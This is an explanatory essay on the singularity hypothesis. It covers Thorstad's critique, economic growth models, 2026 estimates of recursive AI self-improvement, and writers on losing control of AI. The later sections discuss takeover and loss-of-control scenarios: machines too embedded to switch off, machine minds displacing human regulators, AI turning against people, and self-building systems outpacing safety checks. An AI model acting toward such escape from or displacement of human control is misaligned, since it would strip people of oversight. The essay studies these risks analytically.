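Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula is close to a definition, but unlike the proportionality thesis, it separates how much better the designers become from how much harder their work becomes.

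Suppose a machine designs its own improvements, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine further, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. If recalcitrance rises faster than the machine's effort, progress slows.

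Bostrom illustrates the hyperbolic case with a system whose capability has been doubling every eighteen months under constant human effort, a rate he based on Moore's law together with progress in software. Each doubling adds twice as much capability as the one before, so if constant effort achieves every doubling in the same time, recalcitrance must halve with each one. If the system later begins to contribute as much to its own design as its developers do, its capability doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousandfold increase just before eighteen months, when it becomes infinite.

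Yudkowsky wanted to measure something similar, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). These returns are the additional thinking power a mind gains by working on better hardware or better designs for minds. He proposed that researchers write down possible curves for these returns and discard any that conflict with the history of evolution, computing and economic growth.

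He relied heavily on human evolution. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and natural selection kept favouring the increases, which would be surprising if the benefits of a better brain had been falling steeply. This evidence covers the range between apes and humans and may not hold above it. Evolution also involved no reinvestment, since more intelligent apes did not design their children's brains.

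### Searle, Floridi and Dennett

John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, rejected Bostrom's worries in a 2014 review for the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that computers manipulate symbols according to rules without understanding them, so Deep Blue did not know that it was playing chess. He also argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, though people find it convenient to talk as if they did. Since a machine without motives cannot want to harm anybody, Searle thought the fear of a malicious superintelligence was confused.

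Searle's objection is to the possibility of genuine machine intelligence, and it still allows for machines that outperform people. Chalmers had already set the objection aside in 2010 by defining intelligence, in his argument, entirely in terms of behaviour. A heat-seeking missile is dangerous to a pilot even though it has no beliefs about the aircraft. Searle's view matters for whether a machine can suffer or deserve blame, but it gives no reason to think that a machine would improve slowly or be easy to stop.

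Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, criticised both sides in "Should We Be Afraid of AI?", a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He called those who expected true AI "Singularitarians" and those who thought it impossible, such as Searle, "AItheists". He argued that true AI was possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knew how to begin building it or understood human intelligence well enough to copy it. He thought better performance on narrow tasks was no more progress towards true AI than climbing a tree is progress towards the Moon. In his account, machines succeed because people rearrange the world to suit them. For example, engineers automated dishwashing by building a box in which a simple machine can clean the plates, rather than a robot that scrubs them at the sink as a person would.

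Floridi concedes that the singularity is possible in principle, but disputes that it is likely or important. He regarded it as a distraction for people in rich societies from existing problems. His argument about likelihood has weakened since 2016, because engineers who did not first understand human intelligence have built language models that handle text written for human readers. In 2023 Floridi described such systems as having agency without intelligence. This description preserves his view of the mind but is less reassuring about control, since a system that acts effectively without understanding what it is doing may be particularly hard to direct.

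In his 2012 commentary, Daniel Dennett called dependence on the internet a more urgent subject than the singularity. Chalmers replied that a subject can be important even if another matters more. He thought at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about the singularity if there was even a 1 per cent chance of one within a century. Dennett accepted that superhuman machines were possible in principle, but in a 2015 piece for the website Edge he compared the singularity to an urban legend. He was more worried that people might give machines that understand nothing, such as navigation systems and diagnostic programs, authority far beyond their competence, and lose the skills they would need to take it back.

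Dennett therefore objects to the importance given to the singularity. He too forecasts a loss of control, but one that requires no intelligence explosion. Like Lanier, he thinks people could take back the decisions they had handed over, but he adds that they can do so only while somebody still knows how to make them.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption, which most of the 2012 commentators had passed over, that self-improving machines will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate and sustain that growth until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

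He first argues that quantities rarely grow exponentially or hyperbolically for long. One of his examples is world population, which stopped growing hyperbolically. He therefore gives the hypothesis a low initial probability and places the burden of proof on its defenders, who must offer correspondingly strong evidence. He then gives four more reasons for doubt.

One argument against rapid self-improvement is that ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch, even for a better angler. Machines may do research faster than people, but they will also use up the easy discoveries, and even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

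Another argument concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to building better hardware, which requires mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Chip improvements also face physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them together creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any other route to more intelligent machines to run into similar limits eventually, although engineers may find ways around some of them.

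The last reason is that performance has improved much more slowly than hardware. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would believe that the intelligence of computers grew in proportion.

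This last reason depends partly on how one measures performance. Every 400 points added to a chess rating multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially growing odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. But without an agreed unit of intelligence, his evidence for slow growth is also uncertain.

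Thorstad then argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom meets the burden of proof. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that proportionality will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

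Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds three of them plausible but modest. Engineers could simplify a simulated brain once they had one, train machines on more data, or run them on better hardware, but none of these improvements obviously continues until it produces superintelligence. Humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress, he observes, and that has helped only to a limited extent. The other two reasons are that a single insight into software might be enough, and that a machine might at some stage apply its general reasoning to itself. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hypothesis.

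He also rejects Bostrom's use of Moore's law. The research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so effort was not constant and recalcitrance was rising. Under Bostrom's own formula, that evidence does not even support exponential growth in intelligence.

These criticisms show that Chalmers and Bostrom did not prove their growth assumptions. They make the hypothesis improbable only for someone who already found it surprising, so their force depends largely on the reasons for that low starting probability. The claim Thorstad criticizes is also stronger than Chalmers's conclusion, which allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. In the example with equal gains, if each generation took six months, machines would become a hundred times as intelligent as people in about twenty-five years. Diminishing returns would have to set in before then to prevent this.

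### Replies, and a model from 2026

Many of the replies to Thorstad came from online forums. Jaime Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch objected in the comments under *Summary* (Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad and rileyharris, 2024), a digest of Thorstad's paper. He argued that leading models of economic growth, in which ideas get harder to find, still predict hyperbolic growth once AI can replace most human labour. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, and that an economic singularity is a different subject from a technological one. Another commenter thought that developers could work around most bottlenecks, for instance by looking for algorithms that need less data if they run short of it.

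*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how growth can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do the research, and that doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, twice as many systems finish it in 70% of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, all the rest together take less than two and a half more years. But if each doubling takes 2.8 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.4 times as long, so progress slows.

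The general equation is

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is efficiency, C is the available computing power and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. With C held constant, growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Thorstad's fishing argument shows that β is greater than zero, but to rule out hyperbolic growth in this model he would need to show that β is at least as large as λ. The model describes a growing quantity of AI labour, and the paper acknowledges that a model of growing intelligence is still missing.

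The same paper partly supports Thorstad on bottlenecks. In the equation, every improvement feeds back at once, whereas real developers have to run experiments and train a new system before it can help with the next one. The paper calls this delay the "generation time". If it stayed fixed at a month, even a thousandfold gain in every generation would leave capability finite at every date. A finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. According to the paper, any period of faster-than-exponential growth should end, probably when the generation time can shrink no further. This makes a mathematical singularity less likely, but AI could still improve too quickly for people to check each system before it helped to build the next.

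People also disagree about how far growth would have to go to count as a singularity. Under another forum post about Thorstad's paper, by Nicholas Kruus and also called *Summary*, a reader asked why the acceleration had to last so long. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which changed a great deal but was nothing like crossing a black hole's horizon. The reader answered that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world and no longer control their own fate. On that view, people could lose control long before machines were a thousand times more intelligent, and Thorstad's limits might come too late to prevent it.

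Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe do not need the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks they have more to prove. If machines improve slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate the rest. A less powerful machine would have to disempower humanity with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking and social influence. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better informed and better able to deal with it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* partially defends the idea against the philosophers' criticism. It agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety.

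## The economists' tests, 2008 to 2026

Thorstad and the defenders of an intelligence explosion disagreed over what would count as fast progress because intelligence has no agreed unit. Economic output can be measured in money. Statisticians add up the value of everything a country produces, and historians have made rough estimates for periods long before anyone kept accounts. A forecast that output will soon double every month can therefore be tested. From 2008 onwards, several economists turned the singularity into claims of this kind and compared them with the data.

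### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, who had organised the debate on Vinge's ideas ten years earlier, divided human history into eras of steady exponential growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he gives these figures:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
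| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

He calls each switch between eras a singularity, by which he means "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". Growth within an era is exponential, so output never becomes infinite. Hanson reasons that if the next switch resembles the last two, growth will speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, and the world economy will double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and had doubled ten times in the industrial era when he wrote, so he thought another transition might already be overdue.

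Hanson also proposed a cause: machines that could replace human labour. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so replacing labour would affect the economy far more than improving farming or mining. He expected engineers to scan human brains and run them as software. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars to build, but the millionth copy only thousands. His argument required only an almost unlimited supply of machines that worked as well as people, whereas Good's required machines that became more intelligent than people.

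The forecast is weak because it relies on only two transitions. Even if every such transition came from the same probability distribution, a third speed-up would fall between the first two in size only one time in three. Hanson's own estimate also changed a good deal between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that the data "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The earliest figures are also estimates of population, not output, and he assumed that growth between them was steady.

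Another way to read the same history is as one accelerating curve, like the population formula of 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that a naive extrapolation of the long-term trend implies massive increases in the growth rate over the coming century, but that growth has fallen far behind this trend in the last half-century. Choosing between the two readings requires an explanation of what makes growth speed up or slow down.

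### An equation for new ideas

Economists explain most long-run growth by new ideas, because one idea, such as a better seed, can serve every farmer at once. A standard equation for the production of ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in a paper of 1995, is

dA/dt = A^φ × R

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if each discovery makes the next one harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R × A^(φ − 1).

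Suppose research effort stays constant. If φ is less than 1, technology keeps advancing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, growth accelerates until the formula reaches a finite-time singularity.

Steady growth is still possible with φ below 1, as long as research effort keeps growing. If R grows by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by n/(1 − φ) per cent a year. With φ at 0.5 and 1 per cent more researchers every year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. On this account, rich countries have kept growing partly by training more and more scientists, and growth should fade once they run out of people to train.

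Automating research changes the condition. If AI systems do all the research on their own software, as in the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, research effort grows in proportion to A. The exponent then rises from φ to φ + 1, so a finite-time singularity occurs whenever φ is greater than 0. With φ at 0.5, human researchers whose numbers grow by 1 per cent a year produce steady growth of 2 per cent a year. Automated researchers produce an explosion, even though ideas are just as hard to find, because every improvement also adds researchers.

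Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date, as with Kurzweil's "double" exponential. In the stronger kind, output becomes infinite on a particular date. Only the stronger kind is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but the milder kind could still transform the world within a lifetime.

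### How one slow task limits the rest

Aghion and his co-authors also explained why there might be no explosion of either kind. They used the same bottleneck argument as Thorstad, that some essential tasks may be hard to speed up. If a laboratory needs 15 days of data analysis and 15 days of growing cells for each result, one after the other, and AI speeds up only the analysis, each result will still take at least 15 days.

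| Speed of analysis | Days per result | Extra output from doubling the speed again |
|---|---|---|
| as before | 30 | 33% |
| 10 times as fast | 16.5 | 5% |
| 100 times as fast | 15.15 | 0.5% |
| a million times as fast | just over 15 | almost nothing |

The laboratory never quite doubles its output, however fast the analysis becomes. The last column shows the effect on a feedback loop. The first doubling of analysis speed makes the laboratory a third more productive, so if its results improve AI, the loop may be strong enough to accelerate. After a hundredfold gain in speed, another doubling adds only half a per cent and the loop has almost stopped, even though nothing has gone wrong with the AI.

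The slow task also comes to dominate spending as the economy gets better at other tasks. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods that factories make with less and less labour.

Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In "A.I. and Our Economic Future" (2026), he returned to them and took seriously the possibility that machines will one day do every task more cheaply than people, but he sees weak links as a reason to expect the economic effects to arrive slowly. His argument depends on these tasks staying slow. If robots learned to grow the cells ten times as fast, the laboratory's limit would rise tenfold, and AI that can work on any task might keep removing the weakest link.

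### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, looked for signs of a singularity in American statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* first circulated as Nordhaus (2015), and the final version appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021). The results below come from the revised draft, Nordhaus (2017). Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in less than four years, about four times as fast as in Hanson's industrial era but much slower than the doubling in weeks that Hanson expected next.

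Nordhaus starts from the fact that cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow fast, because people also need food, energy and materials. Its effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is greater than 1 if, when computing becomes cheaper, firms switch to it so heavily that its share of their spending rises. If its share falls, the elasticity is less than 1, and further improvements in computing eventually have almost no effect on growth, as with the analysis in the laboratory.

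With an elasticity above 1, "information capital", such as computers and software, gradually comes to dominate production. Since the economy also produces that capital, growth accelerates. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth appears to change little for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. This is the milder kind of explosion, in which output stays finite at every date. Wages also rise, by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

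He turned the model into six tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 in earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growing faster and faster | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | |
| Capital receiving a rising share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
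| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | |
| Information capital forming a rising share of all capital | Rising since 1960 | Positive | more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from computing showing up in other industries | No broad increase up to 2014 | Negative | |

Two tests are therefore positive, but only weakly. Futurism counted two positive tests out of seven in a version of the paper that also tested the prices of capital goods. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". He also found, using 89 categories of spending since 1929, that consumers were shifting their spending very slightly away from the goods whose prices fall fastest, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

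Nordhaus got his dates by extending past trends to the point where capital would receive 80 per cent of income, because growth in his simulation passes 20 per cent a year at about that point. This assumes that capital's share will keep rising at its recent pace, whereas the hypothesis he was testing is that the process speeds up. The date of 2100 therefore shows how slow the trend was in 2015, and is less useful as a forecast. Nordhaus also acknowledged that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors, which are unconnected with computers.

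Nordhaus's data end before the first large language models. An explosion would also show up late in national statistics, because AI could improve rapidly inside a few companies before other firms reorganised their work around it. The tests remain useful as a scoreboard, as Nordhaus intended. Later evidence of economic effects is still modest. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

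### Harder ideas and slower growth

Other economists doubted that growth would even continue at its usual pace. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argued that the inventions of the century after 1870, including electric light, running water, the car and antibiotics, changed life in ways that can happen only once, such as the move from horses to cars. In an earlier paper he asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. He also expected an ageing population, rising inequality, public debt and stalled progress in education to slow growth further.

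Gordon's case is stronger as an account of the past than as a forecast. Nordhaus's productivity figures show the same pattern, rising until the 1950s and then falling. But the decline of one group of inventions does not show that no comparable group will follow. Someone in 1700 who projected forward the growth of the previous thousand years would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate in a field by the number of researchers working in it. They found that this ratio, research productivity, had fallen in farming, medicine, chip-making and the American economy as a whole. For the whole economy it halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

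Thorstad used the figures for chips to argue against an intelligence explosion, but a loop of automated research can accelerate despite them. It accelerates if technology doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort, because each doubling of automated researchers then produces more than enough progress to double them again. In the equation for ideas, the number of doublings of technology per doubling of effort is 1/(1 − φ). Thorstad cited an eighteenfold rise in research effort on chips, which is slightly more than four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of one. For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and his co-authors imply only about a third of a doubling. Their study therefore counts against an explosion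 driven by ideas in general, but not against one in chips or a similar field.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether technology grows exponentially at all. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. This pattern shows no sign of an approaching explosion. But the evidence, like Gordon's, comes from a time when humans did the research, and the theory of explosive growth concerns what happens when machines replace them.

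### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in a 2021 report whether advanced AI could make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times its recent rate. He thought such growth plausible within the century if AI systems could do nearly everything that human workers do.

The argument starts from the fact that two identical factories, each with its own workers and machines, produce twice as much as one. If inventors also find a better method, the two factories produce more than twice as much. An economy that could double all its inputs would then more than double its output, and could use the surplus to double its inputs again in less time. Today's economies cannot double all their inputs, because people do not have more children when they become richer. But companies can build more AI systems and robots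 whenever it is profitable. If these can replace workers, an economy can produce its own labour, and the feedback loop behind the population formula of 1960 operates again.

In such an economy, machines that build copies of themselves already turn one doubling of inputs into one doubling of output, so with any technological progress, output more than doubles. Even the low figure that Bloom and his co-authors found for the whole economy is enough for this.

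Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was not yet justified. Their main uncertainties were how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical production would hold growth back, how much superhuman abilities would be worth, and how quickly automation would proceed.

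The disagreement with Jones and Nordhaus is therefore narrower than it looks. Both sides accept that full automation would make growth much faster and that a few essential tasks left to people could hold it back, but they differ over how long people will keep doing those tasks. People might keep doing the work of nurses or judges because machines do it badly, or because patients and defendants insist on a person. Past data offer little evidence about either reason, since no earlier technology came close to replacing people in general.

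### Three feedback loops

The argument for an intelligence explosion within the AI industry does not require a fully automated economy. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops that they expect machines to automate one after another. Their estimates, which they call very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

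| Loop | Work that machines take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research on AI | Months to train a new system | 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research on chips | Many months to print new chips | 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | about a hundred-thousandfold |

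The last column shows how far each loop could raise effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. Davidson and colleagues think that software and chip technology together have a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together a 90 per cent chance. On these estimates, the faster a loop is, the less likely it is to accelerate. If the software loop does not keep accelerating, an explosion could still follow years later, once robots were building chip factories.

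The even odds for software come from evidence on returns to research. Davidson and colleagues report a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to allow a fast explosion, a slow one or none. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, then at 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes 89 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take about nine times as long as the first. At 3.6, they would take two and a half times as long as the first. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, so progress soon becomes very slow.

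Bostrom had considered a rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think this very unlikely, because training a new system takes about three months, and models of the process show it taking months even with aggressive assumptions. Machines might shorten these delays as they improve, though, and Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that effective computing power could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years.

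### Measuring the loop in 2026

In September 2026, nine economists and AI researchers estimated whether the software loop was already strong enough to sustain itself (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). They ask when AI progress would speed up with no growth in human labour or computing power, and call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". They keep the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite at a finite date.

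To measure capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. The loop has three steps:

1. A more capable AI system increases a company's effective research effort, which includes people, computing power for experiments and AI labour.
2. More research effort makes the software more efficient. Both grew roughly threefold a year in the data, so the estimate is that 1 per cent more effort yields 1 per cent more efficiency.
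3. More efficient software makes the next system more capable. An increase of about 15 per cent adds one point to the index.

The loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index leads to at least one more point in the next round. Given the second and third steps, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent for this to happen. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

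The first step is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that the company's AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

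The result is sensitive to small changes. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The second step is also uncertain, because the threefold growth in software efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. The paper lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold growth a year for all AI software. Using it in place of the older figure, with nothing else changed, would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. On the other hand, engineers' reports are exaggerated, and faster engineers do not speed up a company's research in proportion if it also has to wait for experiments. Two of the paper's authors, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule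 out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress, as cell-growing did in the laboratory. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible provides some evidence for this. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised version, the models made only small contributions.

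An acceleration could also stay narrow if AI systems became very good at improving their own software, where a computer can check the results, but not much better at medicine or management. Software efficiency would then rise rapidly while national output barely changed, and Nordhaus's tests would stay negative during an explosion. Even if the software loop is weak, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop could also produce an acceleration.

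Better data could narrow the range. The companies publish almost nothing about how much of their research budgets they spend running AI systems as researchers, and the paper lists that figure among its main requests for disclosure. Experts consulted in August 2025 gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with good records gave 8 per cent.

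### Growth and control

None of these equations has a term for who directs the machines. Nordhaus's six tests measure productivity, capital and income, although he compares the singularity to an event horizon beyond which computers "leave no room for human interventions", which sounds like a forecast of lost control. An economy could pass all six tests while people still decided what its machines did. People could also lose control of an AI system in an economy growing by 2 per cent a year.

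Ownership is the closest most of the models come to control. Nordhaus points out that even if capital receives nearly all income, people can still receive that income if they own the companies or if governments tax the companies. Hanson similarly expects human owners of land and businesses to grow rich while wages collapse. But a legal title has value only while courts can enforce it, and Hanson also expects fast machine minds to hold key positions of authority and push aside slow human committees and regulators. He thinks machines that are well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, much as short people do not plot to murder tall ones. His growth rates neither support nor undermine this judgement about motives.

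Speed affects control indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Davidson and colleagues are more concerned with which people would be in charge. An explosion in software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company, whose leaders might use it to stage a coup. An explosion that needed mines and factories would spread power more widely.

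In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr that plotted American income per person since 1870 and extended it under several scenarios. In most of them, AI raises growth slightly or not at all. In one version of the singularity, machines learn to produce everything and income rises without limit. In another, machines turn against people and income falls to zero because nobody is left. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for either extreme. Both extremes begin with the same rapid growth in machine intelligence, and a growth model cannot be used to predict which one the economy would follow.

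## Loss of control as a risk under its own name, 2000 to 2026

Growth models don't specify who directs the machines. Between 2000 and 2026, the writers who cared most about that question came to discuss it without using the word "singularity". Later, some of them also left the intelligence explosion out of their arguments.

### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy was sure that it understated the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) accepted that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, and he expected the consequences to be bad.

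Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a single replicator that doubles every hour has more than 16 million descendants after a day. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group could release an engineered plague, or tiny machines that outcompeted the plants and bacteria on which all life depends.

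This argument involves only exponential growth, and the disaster it describes is easy to foresee. Most of the argument does not depend on intelligence either, since people can lose control of a plague as they can of a forest fire.

Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted, and learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski suggested that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated for people to run and "turning them off would amount to suicide". This would happen without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. Kaczynski declined to guess what the machines would do after that. He therefore forecast a loss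 of control and treated everything beyond it as unpredictable, which is a consistent position.

Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the same problems might follow the colonists. Defensive shields, such as the artificial immune system Drexler had proposed for the planet, might attack what they were supposed to protect. That left relinquishment, Joy's term for limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His models were the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that inspectors would find it much harder to police technologies with so many commercial uses. He also asked scientists to refuse dangerous work and report those who did it.

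The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. A ban is also hardest to enforce when, as Joy assumed, people need only knowledge to build the technology. AI has turned out to be easier to police than he expected, because training the most capable systems takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide.

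Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear generator in every house and pessimists predicted a nuclear apocalypse. Neither has happened, and the example is a fair warning against forecasting a technology's future without considering how people will respond to it. But people avoided nuclear war partly because they took the danger seriously, so the example does not show that Joy should have kept quiet.

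### Dropping the word

The organisation most closely identified with the fear of uncontrollable AI had "singularity" in its name until 2013. Yudkowsky and his co-founders named it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In December 2012, Singularity University, a much more optimistic organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

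MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason for changing its name, which was to stop people confusing the two organisations. It did not say that its view of the intelligence explosion had changed. Its market research had also found that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. When MIRI launched its new website, it said it was moving from building a movement to technical research.

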